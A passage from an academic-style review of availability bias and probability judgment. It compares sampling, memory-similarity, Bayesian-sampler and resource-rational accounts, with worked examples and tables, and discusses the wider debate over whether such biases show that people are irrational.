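Now suppose her colleagues eat at one restaurant regardless of what she does and always tell her about a second meal there. She rates that restaurant below 50 percent a third of the time, compared with half the time for restaurants she has to test alone, so she rejects fewer of the places she hears about from others. Le Mens and Denrell conclude that favouring options that are easier to get information about can be consistent with rational behaviour, though an observer could easily mistake it for availability bias. They offer the same explanation for the preference for popular things and for one's own group.

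An estimate can be below average without being too low. Among restaurants that serve a bad first meal, the average rate of good meals is a third, so the rational diner's estimate is the best available for the restaurants she gives up on. She is too pessimistic about some of them, but she can't tell which.

### Do people allow for what they haven't seen?

One objection to all sampling accounts is that a rational person who knows her sample is skewed should correct for it. The diner only needs to remember that one meal is weak evidence. Whether she went back depended only on meals she had already eaten, so she learns nothing more about the food from knowing her own rule for going back. The objection is much stronger when someone withholds cases because of what they show, as when an editor prints only surprising results. The fact that cases are missing is then informative, and a person who ignores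 it is making a mistake she could avoid.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people use such gaps. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each person saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side of the guess. It added some from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin.

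Suppose the first number is 130, the participant guesses "above", and the computer shows 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two missing ones must be below 100, where the possible values average 70, so the best estimate is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70)/6, or 110.

Many participants answered as if the missing numbers didn't exist. A control group, who saw a 70 or a 130 on the screen in place of each hidden number, did much better with the same information. Of the participants who followed a consistent method, 87 percent corrected for the missing numbers either perfectly or not at all, which suggests that the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle.

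Enke's further experiments suggest that the hidden numbers didn't come to mind. People ignored them even when the computer had picked them at random and there was no selection to correct for. People ignored the hidden numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to average, although working out the hidden ones was no harder. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people could make the correction once they thought of it.

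Barron, Huck and Jehiel, in *Everyday econometricians*, found strong neglect of this kind in an investment game where players learned from the results of investments that others had chosen to make. The players knew exactly how the data were produced. The bias grew when the other investors were better informed. This makes sense because better-informed investors pick better projects, so their results make projects in general look even better than they are.

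People do make some corrections in everyday judgments. Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2024), in *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling*, asked 138 British people which countries their compatriots visited more, and another 132 which health problems were more common. Both groups then listed the people they knew who had been to each country or had each problem. In judging frequency, they gave less weight to contacts they knew online than to those they met in person, as they should if social media shows an unrepresentative slice of life. But a person could discount a source this way without working out which cases were missing. The smoothing in the Dutch study may also be a deliberate correction for friends' resemblance to one another, but Galesic and colleagues acknowledge that noise would produce the same pattern.

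Juslin's project also found that when people get no feedback about a case, they sometimes fill in the result they expected and remember it alongside the real ones. An employer who turns down an applicant never learns how he would have done, but she may remember him as someone who would have failed. Over a year, these assumed failures can make her experience seem to support her hiring rule more strongly than it does.

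## Is the bias an optimal design or a by-product of how recall works?

Utility-weighted sampling starts from what a person with time for only a few thoughts ought to think of. A rival approach starts from what psychologists know about recall and works out which errors follow, without assuming that the errors are useful. The economists Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Memory and Probability*. Like Lieder and colleagues, they think people judge probabilities from a sample of memories, but they give a different reason why the sample is skewed.

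### Recall by resemblance

In their model, a person's memory is a store of experiences, each with features such as "flood" or "lethal". The more features two experiences share, the higher their similarity, S. When she considers a hypothesis H, such as "the cause of death was a flood", the hypothesis acts as a cue. Her chance of recalling a particular experience e is

r(e, H) = S(e, H) / Σ S(u, H)

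where S(e, H) is the average similarity between e and the experiences that fit H, and the sum covers every experience u in her memory. The top of the fraction makes floods easy to recall when she is thinking about floods. The bottom represents what psychologists call interference. Everything in memory competes for recall, and whatever resembles a flood competes hardest, so she may think of an accidental drowning or of someone who survived a flood.

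A person comparing two hypotheses tries to recall a fitting experience the same number of times for each. She counts the successful attempts (R₁ and R₂) and ignores the failed ones. Her estimate for the first hypothesis is R₁/(R₁ + R₂).

Suppose she has seen a list of 16 animals and 24 first names. Two animals have an average similarity of 1, as do two names, and an animal and a name have a similarity of 0.2. When she tries to recall an animal, she succeeds 16/(16 + 24 × 0.2), or 77 percent, of the time. When she tries to recall a name, she succeeds 24/(24 + 16 × 0.2), or 88 percent, of the time. She therefore estimates that animals make up 77/(77 + 88), or 47 percent, of the list, when they actually make up 40 percent. If the names were replaced with 24 unrelated words that had an average similarity of only 0.4 to one another, she would recall those less easily, and her estimate for animals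 would rise to 51 percent. If all the items were equally similar to one another, her estimates would be right on average.

### Two experiments on recall

Bordalo and colleagues tested the model in two preregistered online experiments with students at Bocconi University in Milan. In the first, 963 students saw 40 words one at a time and then estimated the chance that a word picked at random from the list was an animal. An accurate answer could earn them €2. They also listed the animals and other words they remembered. One group saw the same mix of words as another, but gave separate estimates for animals, men's names and women's names.

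| Other words on the list | Animals on the list | Average estimate | Animals among the words recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 20% | 22.5% | 40% |
| Names | 40% | 41% | 54% |
| Unrelated words | 40% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Names, split by sex in the question | 40% | 39% | 50% |

All the differences are in the predicted direction, but they vary greatly in size. There is only modest support for the model's explanation of why people overestimate rare things. Students overestimated the rarer animals by 2.5 points and the more common ones by 1 point, and this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Replacing the names with unrelated words had a much larger effect.

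That larger effect is also harder to interpret. The second and fourth groups saw the same mix of words and differed only in the question they were asked, so the difference between them probably arose during recall. The group with unrelated words saw a different list, and some of its members may have noticed while watching that animals were the only category. Their memory for animals could then have been better from the start.

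The students' estimates were also much more accurate than their lists. In the first group, 40 percent of the words they recalled were animals, yet their average estimate was 22.5 percent, so they can't simply have counted the words they wrote down. Students who recalled relatively more animals gave higher estimates, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

The second experiment tested interference from memories that have no bearing on the question. Students saw 40 images, each a word or a number, with 20 in orange and 20 in blue. They then estimated the chance that an image was a word, given that it was orange. The blue images were irrelevant, but the model predicts that blue words will get in the way of recalling orange words. If each differing feature multiplies similarity by δ, a number below 1, students should overestimate the share of orange images that are words when

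a + δb < (1 + δ)/2

where a is that share and b is the share of blue images that are words. When a was 55 percent, students overestimated it if none of the blue images were words and underestimated it if all of them were. With δ at 0.4, the model gives estimates of 60 and 47 percent for these two cases. When a was 70 percent and there were no blue words, the average estimate was about right, which also fits a δ near 0.4. Students recalled fewer orange words correctly when there were more blue ones.

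### Which errors follow

The model offers another explanation of the regression effect that doesn't rely on noise. When two hypotheses are equally homogeneous, it predicts that people will overestimate the less common one. It also allows errors that regression can't produce, because people can give different estimates for two equally common things if the cases of one are more alike.

For example, Tversky and Kahneman found in 1983 that people thought more words in a text ended in *-ing* than had *n* as the second-to-last letter. This is impossible, because every *-ing* word has *n* in that position. But *-ing* words resemble one another, which helps people recall more of them, while words such as *hand* and *lens* have little else in common. Bordalo and colleagues found in a small survey that people do rate *-ing* words as more alike, and they explain the Linda problem similarly. Linda was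 a student activist, and memories of bank tellers who were never activists interfere more with "bank teller" than with "feminist bank teller".

Naming examples from a category can also raise its estimated probability. People judge death from "cancer, heart attack, or other natural causes" to be more likely than death from "natural causes". But they judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" to be less likely than death from "any disease". The model can explain this result only with the extra assumption that untypical examples such as cirrhosis block more common ones from coming to mind.

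Variety has the same effect in the economic applications. Suppose a household gets a large unexpected bill in one month in five. If the bills always have the same cause and the similarity between a normal month and an expensive one is 0.5, the model gives an estimate of 27 percent. If every bill has a different cause, the estimate falls to 18 percent, and the household saves too little. Bordalo and colleagues use this to explain why some people overpay for insurance against one named disaster but hesitate to buy broad cover.

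### What happens to a disaster that nobody mentions?

On this model, people overestimate a rare event when asked about it but otherwise tend to neglect it because it is unlike the typical case. Utility-weighted sampling instead predicts that extreme events should come to mind unprompted.

The driver is fined on a tenth of the visits when he skips the meter. Suppose two fines have a similarity of 1, as do two visits without a fine, and a fine and a visit without one have a similarity of 0.5.

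| What he considers | How much he thinks of fines |
|---|---|
| Skipping the meter, with utility-weighted sampling | 69% of memories |
| Skipping the meter, with recall by similarity | 6% of memories |
| "How likely is a fine?", with recall by similarity | Estimate of 16% |

If memory works only by similarity, a person will usually fail to recall the fines when he is choosing. A sign that mentions the penalty would help by cuing his memory of them.

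The door games favour the theory of Lieder and colleagues on this point, because students tended to recall the extreme outcome first even though it was no more common than the other. Similarity doesn't explain this. Bordalo and colleagues mention in a footnote that they could extend their model to make extreme or surprising experiences more memorable. That would fit the result, but it wouldn't explain why extreme experiences are more memorable.

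Utility-weighted sampling, on the other hand, doesn't explain the error of almost 13 points for the list of animals, because nothing made animals matter more than names or unrelated words. The two theories seem to explain different errors, like the earlier examples of the letter K and the plane crash. Both could be true of the same memory, if similarity to the question and the size of the stakes both affect what comes to mind.

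The model also doesn't show that recall by similarity is badly designed. Someone deciding what to do about a flood probably needs her memories of floods. Bordalo and colleagues take similarity and interference as given, so their model doesn't settle whether a better memory was possible.

### A sensible correction or a faulty memory?

A third approach treats some of the bias as a deliberate correction. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, imagine a visitor to a village fair who wonders how likely she is to knock a coconut off its stick. She remembers one throw, which succeeded. Taking that sample at face value, she would conclude that she can't miss. They propose that people move such estimates toward the middle:

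estimate = (successes + β) / (N + 2β)

Here N is the number of samples, and β measures how strongly she expects middling probabilities. When β is 1, the rule adds one imagined success and one imagined failure, and she estimates her chance at two thirds.

Suppose she always has five samples, with events drawn at their true frequencies. Because of the regression effect, her average estimate is 21 percent for an event with a 10 percent chance and 79 percent for one with a 90 percent chance. The table shows her typical error in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error) with and without the correction.

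| True chance | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 13 | 15 |
| 50% | 22 | 16 |
| Average, if all chances are equally common | 18 | 15 |

The correction helps on average, but it makes estimates of rare events worse. Someone who mostly judges rare dangers would do better without it, or with a smaller β. Zhu and colleagues estimated a β of 0.27 from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" occur in British English. With that value, the error for the 1 percent event would rise only to about 6 points. So whether the correction is rational depends on what a person usually has to judge.

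It can also produce the conjunction fallacy. Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer samples when they check two things at once. Suppose an event has an 8 percent chance and gets ten samples, while the combination of that event and another has a 5 percent chance and gets four. With β at 1, the average estimates are 15 percent for the single event and 20 percent for the combination.

But a faulty memory could produce the same averages. In a model by the researchers Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, people misread each memory with probability d, taking a success for a failure or the reverse, and then simply report the share of successes. Their average estimate is

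(1 − 2d) × true chance + d

Zhu and colleagues show that this average equals the one from their own model whenever d = β/(N + 2β). With five samples and a β of 1, d is one seventh. Someone who reads five memories accurately and then corrects her answer would therefore give the same estimates, on average, as someone who misreads a seventh of her memories. Average estimates for single events can't show which of them is correcting her answers.

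The two models make different predictions about conditional questions, such as how likely frost is on an icy day. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people at the University of Warwick to estimate the chances of icy, frosty, normal and typical weather in England, alone and in combination. They combined the answers into eight sums that should average zero if people misread memories as Costello and Watts describe. Seven of the sums differed from zero in the direction that the Bayesian sampler predicted. The sampler was also the best fit to the average answers of 40 participants, while the misreading model was best for 18 and plain frequencies for one.

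The rest of the evidence is less clear. In a second experiment, 84 people judged weather that was less closely linked, such as cold and rain, and the sums were close to zero, as both models allow. The sampler again fitted most people's averages best (52 of the 84). When Zhu and colleagues fitted the individual answers, the sampler did better only if the number of samples was limited to about 17. With larger samples allowed, the two models fitted equally well in the first experiment, and the misreading model fitted better in the second.

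The conditional questions also don't directly test whether the correction is rational. The models differ on these questions because people in Costello and Watts's model misread both the ice and the frost, while people in Zhu and colleagues' model imagine only icy days and count the frosts. A person could imagine only icy days and still misread some of the frosts, and her averages would match the Bayesian sampler's. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, a later paper that uses the sampler, claims only that it is sufficient to produce the paper's results, not that it is necessary.

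### What more thought should change

The accounts differ more sharply about what happens when people think for longer.

| Account | Two equally common events, one much worse | Effect of drawing more samples on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-weighted sampling | The worse one gets the higher estimate | Shrinks |
| Bayesian sampler | Same estimate | Shrinks |
| Misread memories | Same estimate | Stays the same |
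| Similarity and interference | Depends on how alike the cases are | Stays about the same |

In the last two accounts, extra thought makes a person's answers steadier but no more accurate on average, because she is drawing more samples from a skewed memory. In the first two, the bias exists because samples are scarce, so it should fade as she draws more.

Whether the bias is the right size therefore depends on how much time and effort each sample takes, which Lieder and colleagues concede they have not measured. In the parking example, a driver who recalls 100 memories overestimates the chance of a fine by only a quarter of a percentage point. Recalling them would take half a minute at the 0.3 seconds per memory that Vul and colleagues used for illustration. If someone thinks for longer than that and still makes a large error, it is hard to blame the error on a shortage of samples. A defender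 of the optimal-design view would have to argue that useful memories take much longer to find, or that each one mostly repeats the last.

Lieder and colleagues suggest three ways to measure how long a sample takes. Researchers could time single samples using methods from perception research, or measure how quickly people's choices become more consistent as they get more time. They could also simulate networks of neurons to estimate the minimum time a sample takes. That minimum would show how many samples a person could possibly draw in a given time, and so how far financial incentives could reduce the bias.

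They also predict that time pressure or a distracting task should make people's risk preferences less consistent between gains and losses, and that paying or instructing people to imagine more outcomes should reduce the influence of extreme ones. However, they note that for certain decisions their model predicts *more* bias after more thought. Researchers therefore need to work out what the model predicts for a particular decision before testing it, or they could count either result as support for the theory.

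### Does money reduce the errors?

Paying people for accuracy made no difference in the letter task, but Tversky and Kahneman did not report the amounts, so this is a weak test of effort. The result still fits an explanation based on recall better than one based on scarce samples. If people can search their memory only by first letter, trying harder to find words with K in third place will mostly produce more words that start with K, like *kitchen*.

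The largest payments come from Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, who tested 1,236 students in Nairobi. A correct answer could earn some students $1.30 and others $130, which was slightly more than the median student's monthly income. The tasks did not include availability. They covered four other well-known biases:

- neglecting how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test
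- letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate
- choosing the wrong cards to check whether a rule holds
- giving the tempting wrong answer to a trick question, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball

Students playing for $130 took about 40 percent longer than those playing for $1.30, but the two groups' error rates were statistically indistinguishable in five of the six tasks (two of the biases came in both an abstract and an everyday version). The higher-paid students did clearly better only on the trick questions, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even with a month's income at stake, 40 to 90 percent of answers were wrong, depending on the task. The 68 researchers and students who forecast the results had expected performance to improve by about a quarter.

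A resource account can explain some of this. If the number of samples, s, grows in proportion to time, 40 percent more time gives 40 percent more samples, and a bias proportional to 1/s would fall by only 29 percent. With the study's sample sizes, a drop that small might be hard to detect in some tasks.

It is harder to explain why the students stopped so soon. They had up to 100 minutes, and none of them used it all. Computers chose one of two questions for payment, so raising the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point was worth 65 cents on average. If a month's income took 160 hours to earn, a minute of a student's time was worth just over one cent. An extra minute of thought was therefore worthwhile even if it raised the chance of success by only 0.02 percentage points, so stopping made sense only for students who expected almost no benefit from thinking longer.

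The students may have expected extra effort to help little, and they may have been right. Those with $130 at stake were no more confident in their answers than the others, and within each group, those who took longer did hardly any better. Enke and colleagues suggest that people lacked the right way of looking at the problem. More samples wouldn't supply that, so the study is good evidence against explaining the biases it tested by low effort. It is much weaker evidence about availability, where the samples are memories and more of them could help. However, in a correlation across 25 studies of probability matching, people seemed to use more samples when more was at stake. The fits by Lieder and colleagues also imply more samples for contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* than for people choosing between laboratory gambles.

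A defender could also say that memory limits are fixed, so paying people can't increase their capacity within an hour. This is plausible, but it changes the theory. If a person can't choose to draw more samples, she might still use the ones she has optimally, but the payment test no longer applies, and only a direct measurement of her capacity could show whether the bias is the right size.

### Explanations after the fact

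Before Lieder and colleagues published their theory, Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian just-so stories in cognitive psychology and neuroscience*, criticized models of this type in general. A Bayesian modeller chooses what people believed beforehand, how they interpret evidence and what they value. If the predictions fail, the modeller can change any of these until the behaviour comes out as optimal. Bowers and Davis conclude that such models are unfalsifiable and rarely predict data better than their rivals. They also argue that many of the important constraints on the mind come from biology, evolution and the way it processes information, not from the best solution to a problem. Interference in recall could well be one of these constraints.

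In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that the critics had misdescribed why people build Bayesian models and how they use them, and had not compared the approach with any specific alternative. Bowers and Davis answered that Bayesian explanations sometimes seem to amount to little more than saying that people perform near the optimum. Griffiths later worked on utility-weighted sampling and Chater on the Bayesian sampler.

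Part of the complaint applies to utility-weighted sampling. Its settings differ from one data set to the next, including the number of samples, which ought to reflect a fact about the mind. Lieder and colleagues also argue that laboratory gambles, where people could simply calculate the average payoff, are rare in ordinary life, and that a strategy needs to suit the problems people usually face. This is reasonable, but it lets them excuse a poor result in the laboratory while still counting good results there in the theory's favour.

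But calling the account unfalsifiable goes too far. Its central formula, probability times extremity, was derived mathematically before anyone fitted it to choices, and its predictions can fail. One did in the door game with rare outcomes, where people neglected a 10 percent chance of winning or losing 40 points. Fitting new settings might reduce the discrepancy, but readers can see how much adjustment that takes.

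The reply about specific alternatives is also somewhat weaker now that Bordalo and colleagues have supplied one. Their model is flexible too, because it relies on general intuitions about similarity instead of a formula. A modeller could decide after seeing an error which cases must have been alike. But people can rate how alike two things are without estimating any frequencies, as they did for the *-ing* words, so researchers can fix the similarities first and then check the estimates. A test of utility-weighted sampling would likewise have to fix the cost of a memory before checking the estimates.

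## When does a bias show that people are irrational?

Even if researchers knew exactly how recall works and how long each memory takes to find, they could still disagree about whether people who judge by recall are irrational. Concluding from a measured bias that people are irrational requires an argument, which writers on the availability bias have mostly left unstated. The argument needs four premises.

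1. People's judgments or choices depart from some standard, such as the rules of probability.
2. That standard is the right one for the task.
3. The departure comes from how people reason, and not from a slip or poor information.
4. People had a better method open to them, at a cost worth paying.

If any of these premises is false, the bias may be real, but it doesn't show that people are irrational. Defenders of human reasoning have attacked different premises. Lieder and colleagues list people who think psychologists used the wrong standard, people who think heuristics suit the environment, and people who think the mind makes good use of limited resources. Lieder and colleagues belong to the last group. These defences are harder to combine than they may seem, because anyone who excuses an error for lack of time accepts that it is an error.

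### Do people break a rule?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a co-author of the German letter studies, thinks that biases often don't show that people are irrational. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most so-called cognitive illusions do not violate probability theory. His argument rests partly on frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class of events. Samuels and colleagues quote his example that a frequentist can talk about how often fifty-year-old male pub owners in Bavaria die, but not about the probability that one particular pub owner will. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, so nobody can get the answer wrong.

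Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that this objection doesn't apply to most of their work. Only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article involved the probability of a unique event. Their early availability studies mostly asked about frequencies, which anyone can count. In the *-ing* study, the median estimate for words ending in *-ing* was nearly three times the median estimate for words with *n* as the second-to-last letter, a larger group that includes them.

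Kahneman and Tversky also put the Linda problem in terms of frequencies. They asked 100 Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. Students who estimated the number of bank tellers typically chose the range 13 to 20, and a separate group typically put the number of feminist bank tellers at more than 50. A third group estimated both, and 64 percent gave answers that obeyed the conjunction rule. Gigerenzer objected that, in the comparison between groups, no single student had contradicted herself. Kahneman and Tversky answered that a drug trial can show that one drug works better than another even though no patient has taken both.

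Asking about frequencies helps when people can compare the two answers. In a question about heart attacks, 65 percent of people broke the rule when they estimated percentages, and 25 percent did when they estimated the number of men out of 100. Reversing the order of the questions cut the 25 percent to 11 percent.

Overestimating something doesn't by itself violate the axioms of probability theory, although Lieder and colleagues write that the availability bias does. A woman who thinks murder is 160 times as common as it is can have consistent beliefs. She violates the axioms only if her estimates contradict each other, for instance if she also thinks that murders with guns outnumber murders. People's answers about *-ing* words contradict each other in this way, but their answers about the letter K are only inaccurate. An inaccurate belief may be sensible, since evidence can mislead anybody.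 So the argument that people are irrational depends more on the other three premises for availability than it does for Linda.

### Is it the right rule?

Researchers on both sides usually assume what the philosopher Edward Stein called the "standard picture" in 1996. According to the definition that Samuels and colleagues quote, being rational means reasoning by principles based on the rules of logic, probability theory and so forth.

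Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, objects that psychologists use unnecessarily narrow norms to diagnose illusions. Gigerenzer (2001) adds that finding the right norm requires looking at the problem first, including which cases people have in mind when they answer. A patient who asks about her chances in an operation could be asking about all patients, women of her age, or this surgeon's patients, and the right number differs in each case. Researchers who apply a rule without checking which cases people have in mind may mistake a good answer to one question for a bad answer to another.

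Kahneman and Tversky thought that Gigerenzer was refusing to apply any standard to statements about single events. They called this position normative agnosticism and found it far too permissive. Someone who gives a probability of 0.99 both to an event and to its opposite has surely made a mistake, and most people would agree that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* argues that they misread his objection. On this reading, Gigerenzer accepts that norms for single cases exist, but complains that researchers on heuristics assumed what those norms were without arguing for them.

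Samuels and colleagues point out two problems with the stronger reading. One comes from Gigerenzer's own side of the debate. In a study of staff and students at Harvard Medical School, participants estimated how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, when the test wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. About 50 healthy people test positive for every sick one, so the chance is roughly 2 percent. Only 18 percent of participants gave an answer close to that, and 45 percent said 95 percent. When the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the problem in terms of numbers of people, 76 percent got it right. Gigerenzer and others have used this discovery to teach doctors to reason better, which makes sense only if there was something wrong with the original answers.

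The other problem is that if questions about single events are meaningless, people who answer them with a number are still making a mistake. The right response to "How much taller than is Linda?" is that the question makes no sense, and a strict frequentist should say the same of "How likely is Linda to be a bank teller?"

Objections about norms have more force where the standard is a theory of choice. Gigerenzer (2018) complains that behavioural economists treated departures from rational choice theory as flaws in the mind rather than in the theory. One can fairly ask whether someone who prefers a certain $2,400 to a slightly better gamble has made any mistake. Lieder and colleagues don't raise this question, because utility-weighted sampling is a method for approximating expected utility. They accept expected utility as the standard and argue that people get as close to it as they can.

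### Does the error come from how people reason?

Philosophers have argued that no experiment could show that people reason badly. The best-known version of this argument is *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen, 2012), a reprint of a 1981 essay. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) sets out the argument and replies to it.

Cohen argues that we justify a theory of good reasoning by collecting people's intuitions about particular inferences and looking for the simplest principles that fit most of them. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason, which Cohen calls their *competence*, has to fit principles to the same intuitions and so ends up with the same theory. Competence therefore can't be faulty, and any mistakes must be errors of *performance*, like the ungrammatical sentences that fluent speakers produce when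 they are tired or lose their thread.

Stich replies using the same comparison with grammar. French speakers and Korean speakers have different grammars, and nobody asks which is correct. If people also differ in their competence to reason, there will be several theories of good reasoning, and Cohen needs a way to choose among them. If each person's theory were right for her, or the majority's were right for everyone, some plainly stupid inferences would be rational. Stich thinks we instead criticise reasoning by asking whether experts in that kind of reasoning would accept it on reflection.

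One of Stich's examples shows how hard it can be to tell competence from performance. Researchers showed people four half-covered cards and asked which halves they had to uncover to check whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Only five of 128 university students chose correctly. The right answer is the card with a circle on the left and the card with no circle on the right, and most people missed the second. Some of them insisted that they hadn't needed to look at that card even after seeing it prove the rule false. But when the rule said that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people got it right. A follower of Cohen can say that people have the competence but fail to apply it to the circles. A critic can say that people who can reason about stamps but not circles don't have a grasp of logic.

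The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar argument. He held that describing someone as having beliefs already assumes that she is rational, so the idea of a believer who infers irrationally makes no sense. Stich answers that we describe people as having inconsistent beliefs all the time. He says we have trouble only with errors that we can't imagine making ourselves, and everyone can imagine getting the cards wrong.

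In 2000, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West addressed this dispute with data on individuals. If errors were only random slips, a person's mistakes on one task would not predict her answers on the next. They found that the same people tended to do well on several tasks, and that students with higher scores on college admission tests gave the textbook answer more often. Stanovich and West inferred that random slips can't explain all the errors, and that limited mental capacity explains only some of them. They also used test scores to evaluate the textbook answers themselves. On certain problems about base rates, higher-scoring students were no more likely to give the textbook answer, which is a reason to question whether that answer is correct.

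That check resembles Stich's appeal to experts and has the same weakness, because people who do well in exams have often learned the rules that psychologists use to mark the answers.

People who have seen a skewed sample can reason well and still be wrong, so poor information is a better excuse for a bias than carelessness. But it doesn't excuse every bias. Kahneman and Tversky cite an experiment in which people diagnosed 250 patients, one at a time, and learned after each whether the patient had a rare disease or one three times as common. Afterwards they estimated how often each symptom went with the rare disease. They answered as if the two diseases were equally common, although they had just seen that one was three times as common as the other.

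To blame an error on how people reason, a psychologist has to say how they reason. Gigerenzer thinks a label such as "availability" is too vague to do this, because it can be made to fit any result. Kahneman and Tversky defended qualitative principles by pointing to the Gestalt rules of perception, which have been useful for decades even though they don't predict how people will group every set of dots. The German researchers who studied causes of death took Gigerenzer's complaint more seriously and defined availability precisely enough to test.

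### Did people have a better method?

A person who had no better method available can hardly deserve blame for not using it. To make this idea exact, Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, borrowed from artificial intelligence, where researchers had asked which program makes the best use of a given machine. A strategy is *resource-rational* if, among the strategies that a mind can carry out, it has the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of thinking, judged over the environment in which the person usually lives. For a single decision, they write the best strategy h* as

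h* = argmax [ E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] ]

Here "argmax" means the strategy, among those the person's brain can execute, that makes the bracket largest. The result is the judgment or choice the strategy leads to, and u is its utility. The cost depends on the time t the strategy takes, the mental resources ρ it uses, and the value λ those resources would have if the person used them for something else.

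To apply the formula, suppose the driver at the parking meter uses utility-weighted sampling, measures extremity from zero, and goes with the majority of an odd number of memories. Each memory takes 0.3 seconds, and his time is worth £20 an hour. A wrong choice costs him £1.10 on average.

| Memories | Right | Average loss from mistakes | Cost of his time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 34.1p | 0.2p | 34.3p |
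| 3 | 77% | 25.2p | 0.5p | 25.7p |
| 11 | 91% | 10.0p | 1.8p | 11.8p |
| 29 | 98% | 1.8p | 4.8p | 6.6p |
| 101 | Almost always | 0.0p | 16.8p | 16.8p |

The best number of memories is 29, which takes him nearly nine seconds. A driver who stops at one therefore isn't resource-rational, even though one memory drawn this way is right more often than not. Drawing the second and third memories is worthwhile unless his time is worth more than about £535 an hour.

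It would take even less effort to work out the answer once and remember it, so that next week he pays without thinking. Whether he should be judged against recalling 29 memories or against this habit depends on which strategies he is able to use, and the researcher has to decide that because the formula doesn't specify it. If the researcher includes only what people already do, everybody is resource-rational by definition, but very few people are if looking up the figures is included.

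Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved this equation beforehand, and that people inherit or acquire the resulting rules of thumb. Solving it in one's head would take more effort than it saved. Having a separate rule for every situation would also be too demanding, partly because people would have to choose between the rules. Lieder and Griffiths therefore add a looser definition, in which the best strategy is the one that does best given what the person has been able to learn about her environment. A resource-rational strategy can thus fail in a laboratory, where the problems may be unlike those it is normally used for.

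The article is less clear about whether the definition can show that someone is rational. It describes the underlying idea as a realistic normative standard for the strategies people use, but on the next page it says that resource-rationality is a tool for building models, not a new standard for assessing human judgments, and that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. The second description fits the method better. Researchers revise their assumptions about mental limits until the model matches behaviour reasonably well, so the match can't also prove that the behaviour was rational.

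The approach can still find that people do worse than they could. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, and earn money for each correct answer, they wait for more evidence than they would if they followed the strategy that earns the most. They decide too slowly in this task, although the usual complaint is that people decide too quickly.

### Satisficing and ecological rationality

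Resource-rationality can sound similar to *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's 1950s proposal that people take the first option that is good enough. Someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second if it pays between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the other five. Resource-rationality is a standard for judging strategies like this one. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing meets the standard for certain problems where gathering information uses time or other resources, provided that the person adjusts what she counts as good enough. Satisficing would not meet it in this example if looking at the other five gambles took a second and one of them might pay $1,000.

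*Ecological rationality*, the view that Gigerenzer defends, holds that simple heuristics work because they exploit the structure of the environments where people use them. A heuristic is judged by how well it performs there, even if another strategy would do better, so this approach doesn't need to measure the time and effort that thinking takes. *Rationality wars epistemological boundaries and the limits of reductionism* contrasts Gigerenzer's account, which draws on biological adaptation, with the economist Vernon Smith's non-psychological version, in which market institutions adapt by pooling what many people know.

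All of these ideas are ways to assess methods. Samuels and colleagues point out that "optimal given the constraints" can't apply to a single answer. An answer is right or wrong, or consistent or inconsistent with a person's other answers, whatever method produced it. Lieder and Griffiths seem to rely on this distinction between methods and answers when they write that focusing on the best and worst cases can push people toward "irrational risk aversion", such as a fear of flying, but may be a rational use of attention.

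### How far do the two sides disagree?

Samuels and colleagues think the dispute between researchers on heuristics and their critics is mostly an illusion. They set out eight ways of assessing rationality by applying four standards to both judgments and the mechanisms behind them: the standard picture, accuracy in the conditions a mechanism now faces, accuracy in the conditions it evolved for, and optimality given its limits. They find no claim in any of the eight that one side makes and the other has to deny. Researchers on heuristics agree that people often get frequencies right, and their critics agree that people often get probabilities wrong, or they wouldn't try to teach people to do better. Kahneman and Tversky similarly wrote that they and Gigerenzer didn't conflict on one point, if he meant only that asking about frequencies sometimes reduces some illusions.

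Genuine disagreements remain over what probability means and whether heuristics are precise enough to explain anything. In *Rationality Disputes*, Rysiew (2008) also tries to connect the psychologists' debate with philosophers' theories of justified belief, since the two groups seldom read each other's work.

This agreement is easy to reach because it is so general. Both sides can accept that some of our mental mechanisms are as good as they could be and others aren't, without knowing which kind availability is.

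### Extreme events

The evidence that people overestimate how often extreme events happen is mixed, and much of the apparent error is regression toward the mean. Where people do overestimate, their answers are compared with an official count, a standard nobody disputes. The bias comes partly from reasoning and partly from what people have happened to see or hear. If people use utility-weighted sampling, the part that comes from reasoning is a side effect of a memory suited to making choices. That is a good excuse for someone who had to answer at once, but a weak one for someone who had time to recall more cases.

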